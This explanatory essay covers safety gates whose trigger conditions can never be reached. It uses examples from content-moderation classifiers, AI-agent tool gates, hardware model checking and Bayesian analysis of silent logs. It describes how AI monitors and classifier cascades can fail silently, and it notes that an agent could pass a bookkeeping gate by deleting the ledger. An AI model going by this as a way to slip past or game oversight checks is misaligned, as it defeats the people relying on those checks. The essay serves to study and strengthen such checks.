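# Why a safety check must be able to receive the inputs that trigger it

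## When a safety check can and cannot fire

A safety check is a part of a system that acts when conditions look dangerous. Examples include a smoke alarm and the valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler climbs too high. In software, a bank's program holds back a payment that resembles fraud, and a company that runs a chatbot may pass each reply through a filter before the user can read it. Each of these checks receives inputs, compares them with a stated condition, and acts only if the condition holds.

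Such a check is often called a *gate*. When its inputs meet the condition, a gate blocks the case, escalates it to a person or a stronger system, or raises an alarm. Otherwise, it lets the case through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) applies gates to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts by calling tools. Each gate is a function that takes the tool's name, the details of the call and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". If no gate rejects the call, it runs unchanged. If a gate crashes, the surrounding software records the error and still lets the call run, so that bugs in the gates do not block legitimate work. Calls therefore run by default, even if no gate has examined them properly.

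The *trigger condition* is the value, or combination of values, at which the gate acts. Those values usually come from an *upstream stage*, which is any earlier part of the system that produces, filters or rescales what the gate receives. Large AI services now have several upstream stages, and when a weaker check comes before a stronger one, the stronger check can act only on what the weaker one passes to it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys current practice, describes how Anthropic runs a probe (a calculation on the numbers inside the model that takes little compute) on all traffic and sends what it flags to stronger classifiers. In Google's version, the probe sends about 8% of traffic to a larger language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probe's score, and the larger model checks the cases that fall between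 them, so a wider gap sends it more cases. OpenAI puts a fast topic classifier in front of a reasoning model to catch biological misuse.

In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand use *demand* for an event to which a safety system must respond so that the equipment reaches a safe state. For a gate, a demand occurs when a real hazard is present and the gate ought to act. A trigger condition is defined on the numbers arriving at the gate, so either can occur without the other. A trigger is *reachable* if the whole system, as deployed, can produce it at the gate's input. One concrete run in which it appears there, called a *witness*, proves that it is reachable.

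### A gate with two conditions

Suppose a company carries messages between its customers and wants to block those that help someone plan an attack. One team builds a severity stage, which rates the harm each message could lead to as a whole number from 0 to 10. Another builds a confidence stage, which rates how likely the severity rating is to be right, from 0 to 1. A third team writes the gate, which blocks a message when severity is at least 8 and confidence is at least 0.9. The gate requires high confidence because the company does not want to block innocent customers' messages on a guess.

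The confidence stage was trained on past messages, few of which were severe, so it gives lower confidence to messages at the top of the severity scale. Suppose the highest confidence it can give is 0.95 for messages below severity 5, and 0.95 − 0.0625 × (*s* − 5) for messages of severity *s* from 5 upwards.

| Severity | Highest confidence | Severity at least 8? | Confidence at least 0.9? | Gate blocks? |
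|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.89 | no | no | no |
| 7 | 0.83 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.76 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | 0.64 | yes | no | no |

The gate blocks a message only if its severity is at least 8 and its confidence is at least 0.9. A rude complaint with severity 5 and confidence 0.95 correctly passes, but a bomb plot with severity 9 and confidence 0.7 passes too. Under this formula, confidence is at least 0.9 only when severity is 5.8 or lower, so no message can trigger the gate.

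Each part of the system may be working correctly. The severity stage rated the plot correctly. The confidence stage may also be right, because if 70% of its most confident ratings of 9 prove correct, then 0.7 is the accurate figure. The gate's code works, and it blocks if a tester enters (9, 0.95) by hand. A dashboard that charted the two scores separately would also look healthy, since it would show severities of 8 and over and confidences above 0.9. Even if the two scores were independent, high values of both would coincide less often than either occurred alone. Here the scores are negatively related, and high values of both never occur together.

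Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.7 would make the gate start to block messages of severity 8 and 9, but it would still pass every message of severity 10, because the confidence for those messages never exceeds 0.64. To choose a threshold that works, the company has to know which severity and confidence scores occur together.

Let *D* be the set of dangerous cases, *f*(*d*) the values that reach the gate after the upstream stages process a case *d*, and *T* the set of values that trigger the gate. The gate stops *d* only if *f*(*d*) is in *T*. If this isn't true of any *d* in *D*, the gate provides no protection, even if it sometimes fires. For example, if the confidence stage made one exception, for a famous film quotation about a bomb that it had processed thousands of times, the gate would block the quotation every week. This would prove that (9, 0.95) can occur, but the gate would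 still let every real plot through.

### Five ways to lose the trigger

The simplest reason a safety check cannot fire is that its threshold is higher than any score it can receive. This could happen with a real moderation service. Microsoft's *Image Operations*, the reference page for the company's image filter, lists 0, 2, 4 and 6 as the possible severities for a picture. *Azure Content Safety* documents a wrapper, software that makes the service easier to use, in which the user sets a threshold from 0 to 7. A user who chose 7 to block only the worst pictures would have a check that no picture could trigger.

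By default, the wrapper uses the highest of the four harm ratings, but it can also average them. With averaging on and the threshold at its default of 2, a text that is harmful in only one category can't reach the threshold, because even the maximum rating of 7 for violence and 0 for everything else averages 1.75. Such a text passes unless it matches a list of banned terms. Both results follow arithmetically from the published scales, and neither document reports a user encountering them. A check whose threshold lies within the scale can also fail if the scores vary too little. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) simulated a grading system in which a small model passes its less confident decisions to a large one. The stated confidence of one small model, Gemini Lite, varied so little that no threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 brought the results close to the large model's.

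In the message company's case, each value occurs, but never in the combination the check requires. Hardware can have the same problem. A storeroom alarm is set to sound if the door opens while the room is dark, but opening the door switches on the light. The alarm never sounds, even though the room is dark every night and the door opens every day. Adding a condition with "and" makes a rule look more careful, but it also reduces the situations in which the rule can act.

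Mismatched names can also keep a check from receiving its input. Suppose a clinic's prescribing program looks for a field called "allergy", but a new intake form stores the information under "allergies". The program treats the missing field as "no allergies" and approves penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a real mismatch of this kind in AFS, a platform for AI agents that do scientific research. An agent put the question number in front of the name of each of the twelve commitments in a research plan. The agent reported 11 of the 12 as fulfilled, but the platform, which matched names exactly, counted zero. No component raised an error, because each record was valid by itself. Few designers consider what their check does when a value is missing. In AFS the result was safe, because two steps later a gate blocked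 the agents from writing a paper without fulfilled commitments. The clinic's program would instead approve the prescription.

An earlier layer can also remove or rewrite the dangerous part of a case. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to condense customers' letters before a gate scans them for threats. If the model turns "I will burn your office down" into "Customer is dissatisfied and requests contact", the gate correctly finds no threat in the summary. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested how damaged evidence affects a pipeline with decision, audit and escalation stages. He used 60 cases based on consumer complaints, each in a clean version and in three others with evidence compressed, partly missing or contradictory. The rate at which stages did their job fell in all nine comparisons with the clean version, but the share of outputs in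 the correct format tended to rise. A gate that checked only the format would therefore have rated the damaged runs at least as healthy as the clean ones. Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage noticed the damage every time, but the escalation stage repaired none of it. The test covered one model in one run, and its measure of success relied on the model's own verdicts, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a cleaner design. It kept the stages, calls and budget fixed, varied only what passed between two stages, and found accuracy losses of up to 40 points.

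Last, the gate may never run. A bank checks payments in its website's code, then launches a phone app that sends payments by another route. The IdeaHorizon Team lists five questions for designers to answer before adding a strong gate, and one is whether the gate sits on a path that the system takes. The team includes it because a gate that is never reached looks, from outside, exactly like one that always passes.

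In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a similar problem in their own software, which gives an AI agent a limited number of attempts at a task and checks each one. One task used up all its attempts on every run and ended as an ordinary failure. The agent had never started the task, because a security setting withheld a variable it needed and it exited at once with empty output. The software enforced the limit and kept orderly records, but those records showed four failed attempts when the agent had made none.

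Some safety checks run, but on the wrong material. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a system whose last layer inspects the outputs of an AI application. The test data contained no outputs, so that layer ran on a copy of the input. *Silent Success* (2026) reports a check that ran and passed every time its author saved a change to a code repository. The check read only the new changes, so it missed sensitive content exposed in material saved earlier. Knowing that a check runs does not show what it is unable to detect, though it is reassuring either way.

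### Two kinds of silence

Suppose a dairy and a paint factory have the same alarm, set to sound at 150 degrees, and neither alarm has sounded in ten years. The dairy's tanks never went above 90, so its alarm was never needed. At the paint factory, a tank passed 150 twice, but the alarm stayed silent because its sensor could not read above 120. Luck or some other safeguard prevented a disaster.

Lundteigen and Rausand give a formula that separates these situations. For a safety system that faces demands less than once a year, the frequency of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by the average probability that the system fails when a demand comes. If there is one demand every two years, a system that fails on 1% of demands lets through one hazardous event every 200 years. If the hazard cannot produce the input that triggers the system, the system fails on every demand and lets through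 one event every two years, the same as having no system. If the demand rate is zero, there are no hazardous events whatever the system's condition, so an idle gate does little harm where the hazard never occurs. It still needs upkeep, though, and may fire without cause. Lundteigen and Rausand mention railway signals that trip by mistake and leave staff to direct trains by hand, with more room for human error.

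The log could be empty at either factory. *False assurance* is confidence based on a gate's silence when the gate would have been just as silent with the hazard present. Engineers have long known that standby equipment can lead to it. The IADC Lexicon's *Demand Mode of Operation Safety Systems*, which reproduces an international standard's definition, notes that such systems spend most of their time waiting and are subject to hidden failures, which periodic tests generally reveal. Those tests can find a rusted valve, but they miss an unreachable trigger because the gate itself works. If a technician heats the alarm's own input to 150 degrees, the alarm will sound at both the paint factory and the dairy.

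### Rare triggers, wrong scores and empty passes

A trigger that nobody has seen may be rare or unreachable. A nuclear plant's emergency systems, for example, may work properly and still go decades without being needed. Waiting does not distinguish the two cases, because the check stays inactive in both, but making the system produce the trigger once from a realistic starting case shows that the trigger is reachable. In the evaluation in *Reason Less, Verify More*, one of four gates accounted for most of the improvement in the agent's success, and the others contributed little on the tested tasks. Those tasks may seldom have called for the other gates, or the gates may have fired without changing the outcome. Their low contribution alone could not rule out a trigger that never occurs.

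A detector that misjudges what it receives is a more familiar problem. If the severity stage mistakes a bomb plot for a recipe and rates it 2, the gate does not fire, but the next plot may get a 9, and a working gate would stop it. Better training can lower such a detector's error rate. In the message company's system, every plot would pass even if the severity stage rated them all correctly. The two problems overlap when the errors are systematic. If a severity stage rates every plot at 7 or less, it is a poor detector, and a gate with a threshold of 8 can never fire on a plot.

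A *vacuous pass* is a passing result that holds only because the situation being checked never arose. Researchers in model checking, which verifies hardware and software designs by exhaustive search, have studied such passes for decades. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example in a bookkeeping gate that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorise, so an agent could pass by deleting the books. Another of their gates checked for invented legal citations, but it detected a citation only if it named a series of law reports on the gate's reference list. When a document cited a fictitious case in an unlisted series, the gate detected no citations and passed it.

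Vacuous passes and unreachable triggers overlap, but a vacuous pass is a result on a particular occasion, whereas an unreachable trigger is a property of the system. The bookkeeping gate passes an empty ledger vacuously but still catches an unbalanced one, so its trigger is reachable. The citation gate is worse, because invented citations in unlisted series can never trigger it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), a study of flaws in a program that verifies evidence files, states that "nothing bad was found" is informative only if someone has separately established that the detector can fire.

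### Why each team's tests miss it

The three teams at the message company each test their own part of the system. The severity team compares its ratings with those of human experts. The confidence team compares its numbers with how often the ratings prove right. The gate team feeds in pairs on either side of the thresholds and confirms that the gate blocks the right ones. All three sets of tests pass, as they should. But no team is responsible for testing how the parts work together, so none checks whether the pairs that the first two stages produce for dangerous messages include any that the gate would block.

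Aerospace engineers have a rule that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so faults of a whole system need tests of the whole system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) compare this rule with current practice in AI in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They searched more than 4,000 documents and found 58 on AI audits that looked at how parts fit together. Only six of those assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible. The wider literature focuses even more on single components. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, and 57.3% of them assess the model. Davis and colleagues put the share that covers the full system at 3%. Most of these measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, so they are only indirect evidence about safety gates, but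 they show which parts of a system researchers usually assess.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), from the field of industrial safety, argues that losses from interactions among components that all work as designed are growing in number and importance. Such an interaction can make a gate unreachable without anyone changing the gate. Suppose the message company's confidence stage used to give 0.95 to nearly everything, including severe messages, so the gate worked. The confidence team then retrains its model so that its numbers match how often the ratings are right. The team's benchmark improves, but confidence on severe messages falls to 0.7. At that confidence, the gate can no longer stop a bomb plot, even though its code and thresholds are unchanged and its tests still pass.

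## Formal verification: requirements that hold because their condition never occurs

None of the message company's three teams tested the whole system. Model checking, by contrast, examines a whole design at once. An engineer describes the design as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes each requirement as a logical formula. A program then searches every run the description allows. Testing covers less because it tries only some of the possible inputs, as Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* (2008). If the design breaks a requirement, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that the engineer can follow step by step to the violation. When Armoni, Fix and colleagues wrote *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* in 2003, most model checkers reported a pass without giving an example of a run that met the requirement for the right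 reason.

### Requests that nobody sends

A chip may have an arbiter, a component that gives the other components access to memory. Suppose its designers require that the arbiter eventually grant every request. In the notation of model checking, this requirement is AG(req → AF grant). "A" means "on every possible run from that moment", "G" means "at every moment", "F" means "now or at some later moment", and "→" means "implies".

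Suppose a mistake in the model holds the request line at zero. No request arrives, so no request goes unanswered, and the model checker reports that the requirement holds. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P never occurs, the statement is true whatever Q is. The same model would satisfy the opposite rule, that no grant ever follows a request.

The requirement can hold even if the arbiter does not work. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, describe a case in which the system's surroundings control the requests and never send one. The requirement then holds for any system connected to those surroundings. The "if" part of a conditional is its antecedent, and Gurfinkel and Chechik credit the term *antecedent failure* to Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*.

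A gate's specification usually has this form. The message company might require the gate to block any message with severity of at least 8 and confidence of at least 0.9. Given the formula that caps confidence, a model checker would prove this rule, because no message can meet the condition. If the company instead required the gate to block every dangerous message, the model checker would reject the rule and return a counterexample, such as a bomb plot with severity 9 and confidence 0.7. The second rule is more useful but harder to write, because the engineers must define danger without referring to the scores. That is often possible for a circuit, where a dangerous state is a particular combination of signals. For text messages, the company may have no definition of danger other than the scores.

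### Replacing one part at a time

Antecedent failure is easy to see in a short rule, but real specifications can contain dozens of nested conditions. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave a general definition, which they developed further in 2001. A requirement passes *vacuously* if it holds and contains at least one part that the engineer could replace with anything without making the requirement fail.

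Nobody can try every possible replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi later showed that for a part that occurs once, it is enough to try the one that makes the requirement hardest to satisfy, because a system that passes that version would pass all the others. This replacement is "false" if an even number of negations apply to the part, and "true" if an odd number do. "If req then grant" means the same as "not req, or grant", so *req* has one negation and becomes "true", while *grant* has none and becomes "false". For the arbiter, the procedure runs as follows.

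1. Check the original rule, AG(req → AF grant). Suppose it holds.
2. Replace *grant* with "false". The rule becomes AG(¬req), which means that no request ever occurs.
3. Check the new rule. If it holds, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a request. Since the system satisfies the original rule, a grant must follow that request, so the run is a witness that the original passed for the intended reason.
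4. Restore *grant*, replace *req* with "true" and check again. The rule is now AG(AF grant), which means that grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks.

Three versions of the arbiter pass the original rule but differ on the modified ones.

| Arbiter | Grants every request? | No request ever occurs? | Grants keep coming regardless? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues grants only on request, and some requests come | yes | no | no | passes for the intended reason |
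| Issues grants only on request, and no requests come | yes | yes | no | passes vacuously |
| Issues grants on a timer, and some requests come | yes | no | yes | passes vacuously |

According to Armoni and colleagues, the usual practice in industry was to write extra formulas by hand to check whether a rule's precondition could occur. The replacement method generates these formulas automatically. It also finds parts that have no effect deep inside a specification, where an engineer might not think to look.

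Researchers still disagree about what it means for part of a formula to make no difference, especially if that part occurs several times. Armoni and colleagues showed that under the original definition, a vacuous pass can stop being vacuous when someone adds an unrelated variable to the model. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of the rule "if *p* is true now, it will remain true in the next state". Both groups proposed definitions meant to avoid this weakness. In *Semantic Vacuity* (2015), Petric Maretic, Torabi Dashti and Basin wrote that no definition was universally accepted, although all of them generalise antecedent failure. The dispute matters little for a simple gate, because its trigger condition typically appears once, as the antecedent.

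### What lay behind the passes

Beer and colleagues, quoted by Ball and Kupferman, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment (the engineers' assumptions about the inputs the design will receive). The figure comes from one laboratory's experience with hardware in the 1990s. It covers first runs, when engineers have not yet corrected their models, so it does not estimate how many vacuous specifications remain in finished products.

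Armoni and colleagues describe one such pass in an Intel design. A requirement about consecutive events held only because a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at a constant value, so the sequence the requirement governed could never occur. The engineers could easily see what was wrong when the tool reported that a whole phrase of the formula did not affect the result, but a report about a single signal inside that phrase was much harder to understand.

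At Intel, vacuity checks were useful mostly when engineers had simplified a model too far. A full processor has too many states to search, so engineers remove parts of the design and add assumptions until the model checker can finish. Sometimes they remove the part that produces a rule's condition, and the rule then passes because its condition never occurs. This resembles a gate whose upstream stage no longer produces the trigger, except that the fault is in the model and the real chip may be fine.

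The checks could also be slow. Armoni and colleagues give times for seven requirements from real processor designs. Proving one of them took 611 seconds, and checking it for vacuity took 16,132 seconds, about 26 times as long. For another, the times were 1,265 and 1,765 seconds. The practice spread anyway, and according to *Timed Vacuity*, which extends the idea to rules with time limits, most industrial model checkers now include vacuity detection.

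### Simulated drives that never meet the condition

When a full search is impossible, engineers use tests instead, and a rule can pass them vacuously. Ball and Kupferman say a rule has *strong vacuity* if part of it makes no difference in any run of the system, as when the system can never produce the rule's condition. It has *weak vacuity* if that part made no difference in the tests that were run. Weak vacuity means either that there were too few tests or that the vacuity is strong, and engineers cannot tell which from the test results alone.

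Measuring how much of a program the tests ran does not solve this. Ball and Kupferman give the example of a program that sorts a list and a separate specification that checks its output. Tests can run every line of the sorting program, making it look thoroughly tested, while some branches of the specification never run.

Cars and medical devices are harder to verify because quantities such as speed and pressure vary continuously. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that for the usual mathematical models of such systems, no algorithm can decide in general whether a requirement always holds. Engineers therefore simulate the system many times and check each trace, the record of how its quantities changed. Under one of the paper's rules, if a vehicle exceeds a speed of 100 within 40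 seconds, its engine speed must be above 3,000 throughout the first 30 seconds. A trace in which the vehicle never exceeds 100 satisfies this rule even if the engine is off.

Dokhanchi and colleagues find such traces with a second formula, the *antecedent-failure mutation*, which states that the rule's condition never occurs. A trace that satisfies the mutation is vacuous and gives no evidence about the response that the rule requires. The formula must cover exactly the period in which the condition could matter. For a rule that each request in the first 5 seconds must get an answer within 10 seconds, the mutation states that no request occurs in the first 5 seconds. For nested rules, an algorithm adds the time limits. If a condition matters 4 to 6 seconds after a moment that falls between seconds 1 and 2, the relevant period runs from second 5 to second 8.

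They applied this to a demonstration model of a car with an automatic transmission. They used a tool called S-TaLiRo to search for inputs that would make the car break each of four requirements, then counted the vacuous traces.

| Requirement | Vacuous traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 | 2,000 |
| After a shift into first gear, no further shift within 2.5 seconds | 1,994 | 2,000 |
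| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds | 97 | 307 |
| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 seconds, and engine speed stays at or below 4,500 from then on | 1,996 | 2,000 |

For the second requirement, only six of the 2,000 simulated drives tested the rule. The proportions depend on this model and search tool, so they are not a typical rate for simulations. But at least a few traces met each condition, which shows that the conditions are reachable in the model. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest using the counts to choose starting points from which the condition will occur.

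Some rules pass on every trace because of how they are written. In a survey of people who knew this kind of logic, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked for a formula stating that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One person wrote that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in that period, the "if" condition is false at that moment and the formula is true, so even a parked car satisfies it. If the speed is above 100 for the whole period, the formula is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The formula for the last requirement in the table has the same structure, so a car that starts from rest satisfies it immediately, even in the four traces that reached 80.

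An engineer can find this kind of mistake without running a simulation. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran their software on 87 specifications that volunteers had written with a graphical tool. Five were either always true or impossible to satisfy, nine contained a redundant requirement, and five contained a part that could never affect whether the specification held.

### Vacuous passes that do no harm

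Beer and colleagues found a real problem behind every vacuous pass, but *Temporal antecedent failure* (Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah, 2007) reports that engineers did not regard all the vacuities they found in practice as problems. Detection could also be slow, so a user might wait a long time for a report of no interest.

A pedestrian crossing shows how a vacuous pass can be harmless. Its designers require that the walk signal eventually appear after someone presses the button. If the signal appears every two minutes anyway, the press makes no difference, and the pass is vacuous under the general definition. The button may be a waste of money, but everyone who presses it still gets a walk signal, as with the arbiter that has a timer.

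Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah responded by narrowing the definition of vacuity. Their *temporal antecedent failure* extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a rule might apply only after a request, an acknowledgement and a block of data have arrived in that order. If requests and acknowledgements occur but data never follows, the rule never applies. The pedestrian crossing does not have this fault, because people do press the button. In the three researchers' experience, this narrower kind of vacuity always indicated a problem in the model, the environment or the requirement. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) derived the vacuity result and an explanation of its cause from the state machine that represents the original requirement, with hardly any increase in total running time.

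Shoham Ben-David co-wrote both the 1997 paper and these later ones. The two claims may be compatible, since the 1997 method handled a limited range of formulas, and later methods that handled more probably also produced more harmless reports. The narrower definition still covers the most important case for safety, a gate whose trigger condition never occurs.

Even so, the experience behind it comes from engineers who expected their conditions to occur. A memory arbiter that never receives a request is obviously broken, but the owners of a fire alarm hope it never has to sound. If a dairy's tanks cannot get hot enough to set off their alarm, a model checker will report antecedent failure in the alarm's specification even though the dairy is safe. To distinguish this from the paint factory's case, the engineers can use the model checker to check whether any run reaches a dangerous state and,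 if one does, whether any run contains both the danger and the trigger. At the dairy, no run reaches a dangerous state. At the paint factory, at least one run does, but no run contains both the danger and the trigger, so the gate cannot respond to the hazard.

### What a proof can settle

One witness, meaning a run in which the trigger occurs, proves that the trigger is reachable, even if nobody understands the rest of the system. Proving that a trigger is unreachable requires an argument that covers every possible run. A model checker can supply that argument, but only for the runs in its model, so whether the result holds for the real system depends on how the two differ.

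A model that allows more behaviour than the real system can safely be used to show that a trigger never occurs. Gurfinkel and Chechik restate a theorem from earlier work that if one model can match every behaviour of another, any rule about all runs that holds in the first also holds in the second. "The trigger never occurs" is such a rule, so if it holds in a model that includes everything the real system can do, it also holds in the real system.

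This can make a proof very easy. Microsoft's image filter gives pictures a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6, so an engineer can model it as a box that may output any of those four numbers at any time. A threshold of 7 is unreachable in that model and therefore in the real service, and the engineer doesn't have to examine how the filter judges pictures. The same approach would fail for the message company, because a model that allowed any severity from 0 to 10 with any confidence from 0 to 1 would include the pair (9, 0.95), and the trigger would look reachable. The real system may be unable to produce a witness found in such a model, so the engineers must reproduce the witness on the real system before they rely on it. To prove the trigger unreachable, they would need the formula that links the two scores, and a trained model rarely comes with one.

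A model that excludes behaviour that can occur in the real system causes the opposite mistake. Suppose engineers model a railway line and assume that no train exceeds 120 km/h. The model checker will then prove that an alarm for trains travelling above 140 km/h can never be triggered. On the real line, a train with failed brakes passes at 150 km/h and sets off the alarm. The proof was correct for the model, but the speed assumption had excluded every train that could trigger the alarm.

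Over-constrained models of this kind are a common concern in industry. In verification, a *cover* is a request for the tool to find a run that reaches a particular situation, and it fails if no such run exists. According to Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs*, most of the design bugs that model checking misses in industrial use can be reduced to a failing cover. An engineer could look for the cause by removing one constraint at a time and rerunning the check, but this can take a long time if the model is large. The article describes a method that uses fewer runs to isolate a minimal set of constraints that together cause the failure. If one of these constraints is unrealistic, the engineer corrects the model. If they all reflect the real system, the trigger is probably unreachable and the design needs attention.

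### Boundaries that nobody can cross

Claims that a safeguard "cannot be bypassed" can be vacuous too. If a device signs payments after an approval step and someone destroys its signing key, no signature can bypass the approval step, because the device can no longer sign anything. The same claim would be true of the device's power light, which does not check payments at all.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, exclude such cases in a framework for high-risk automated systems. They analyse the routes by which an action can occur, where a route includes every decision, credential and component that the action needs. In their definition, a boundary is non-bypassable if it meets three conditions:

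- the design claims it as the final boundary for the action;
- at least one feasible route to the action exists;
- every feasible route passes through the boundary.

The second condition is there to prevent vacuity, and the device with the destroyed key fails it.

Wu and colleagues' example of a signing device meets the second condition but fails the third. In normal use, one party issues the command and another controls the boundary, so neither can produce a signature alone. But a third party, which controls software updates, can install maintenance firmware and use it to sign without reaching the boundary. A diagram of the normal workflow would not show this route.

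The existence condition ensures the action is possible, but it does not require the boundary ever to refuse it. If the message company's gate lay on every route to delivery, it would be non-bypassable under this definition, even though it lets every bomb plot through. A safety gate therefore needs a further existence condition, that at least one dangerous case reaches it in a form that makes it act.

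As with model checking, the results hold only for the model the analyst supplies, and the framework does not find routes the analyst left out. Wu, Wang and Zhang work for Havenlon, whose protocol is their main case. They found that the normal route to an action in that protocol needs five independently controlled parties, while a route that replaces a certificate needs only three. They left open whether anyone can bypass the boundary in the deployed system.

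## Probability: what a silent check shows

Engineers who cannot prove that a gate's trigger is unreachable can still examine its log. Suppose the message company's log covers 5,000 messages and the gate fired on none of them. The company wants to know how likely the gate is to be *dead*, meaning that no dangerous message can trigger it.

### How silence changes the odds

Let *q* be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that the gate is dead. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the share of cases that are dangerous, and *d* the detection rate, the share of dangerous cases on which a working gate fires. The log covers *n* cases. Assume for now that the cases are independent and that the gate never fires on harmless ones.

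A dead gate is certain to stay silent. A working gate fires only if a case is dangerous and the gate detects it, which has probability *hd*. It therefore stays silent through one case with probability 1 − *hd*, and through all *n* with probability (1 − *hd*)ⁿ. The probability that the gate is dead and silent is *q*, and the probability that it works but is silent anyway is (1 − *q*)(1 − *hd*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a silent gate is dead:

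*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *hd*)ⁿ)

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, and that 100 of 1,000 companies have dead gates and 900 have working ones. If one message in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 10 of the working gates stay silent through 5,000 messages, so about 110 gates are silent and 100 of them (91%) are dead. If one message in 100,000 is dangerous, about 860 of the working gates stay silent, so only about 10% of the silent gates are dead.

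| Hazard rate | Hazards expected in 5,000 cases | Chance that a working gate stays silent | Chance that a silent gate is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 | 11% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 64% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 96% | 10% |

The same log can therefore be strong evidence of a dead gate or almost none, and the company cannot tell which unless it knows roughly how often demands occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same pattern in tests where people try to make a model produce harmful output. A model that produces harmful output at a rate of one in 1,000 trials has a 0.7% chance of producing none in 5,000 trials. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 95.1%.

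Since (1 − *hd*)ⁿ is never more than 1, the formula never gives a value below *q*. Silence therefore either raises the chance that the gate is dead or leaves it unchanged.

However, quiet months can reasonably lead a manager to think that attacks are rare. Suppose the company initially considers hazard rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely. After 5,000 silent messages, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that the gate is dead rises from 10% to 19%. But if the higher rate is the true one, there is a 91% chance that the gate is dead, so the company is less likely to be protected if attacks are more common.

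A few known hazards give far more evidence than a long log of ordinary messages. If one real bomb plot passes through the whole system and the gate stays silent, the chance that the gate is dead rises from 10% to 53%. After two, it is 92%, about the same as after 5,000 ordinary messages without an alarm, if one in 1,000 is a hazard. Kaur makes a similar comparison for tests of models, using an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, it gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts on which an unsafe model would do harm once in 1,000 trials.

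Software testers have a related problem, since a program may pass its tests either because it has no faults or because the tests could not reveal its faults. Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* studies how to draw conclusions from a run of tests without failures. It uses a program's *testability*, roughly the probability that the program will fail under test if it contains at least one fault. Low testability weakens the evidence from a clean run, just as a low hazard rate weakens the evidence from a silent log.

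The 10% figure for *q* is an assumption, and the answer depends on it. If the company starts with a 1% chance that the gate is dead, 5,000 silent messages raise that chance to 48% if one message in 1,000 is hazardous, but leave it at about 1% if one in 100,000 is.

A lack of false alarms is also evidence that a gate is dead, just as a smoke alarm that has never reacted to burnt toast may be broken and is worth checking. Suppose a working gate would fire on one harmless message in 1,000, while a dead gate never fires. After 5,000 messages without an alarm, there is a 95% chance that the gate is dead, even if only one message in 100,000 is dangerous.

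Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. They examine nuclear-plant safety software that has passed every test, using a model in which each outcome can depend on the one before. In the extreme case, where every outcome repeats the last, a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one. In the message company's case, attacks might arrive in bursts. Suppose that whenever one message would make a working gate fire, the next would do so 90% of the time. If the overall rate is still one hazard in 1,000, the chance that the silent gate is dead falls from 91% to 15% under Salako and Zhao's model, because 5,000 messages could easily contain no burst.

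### What the rule of three measures

An analyst who does not know the hazard rate may try to estimate it from the log. The usual tool is the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can put its rate at no more than about 3%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

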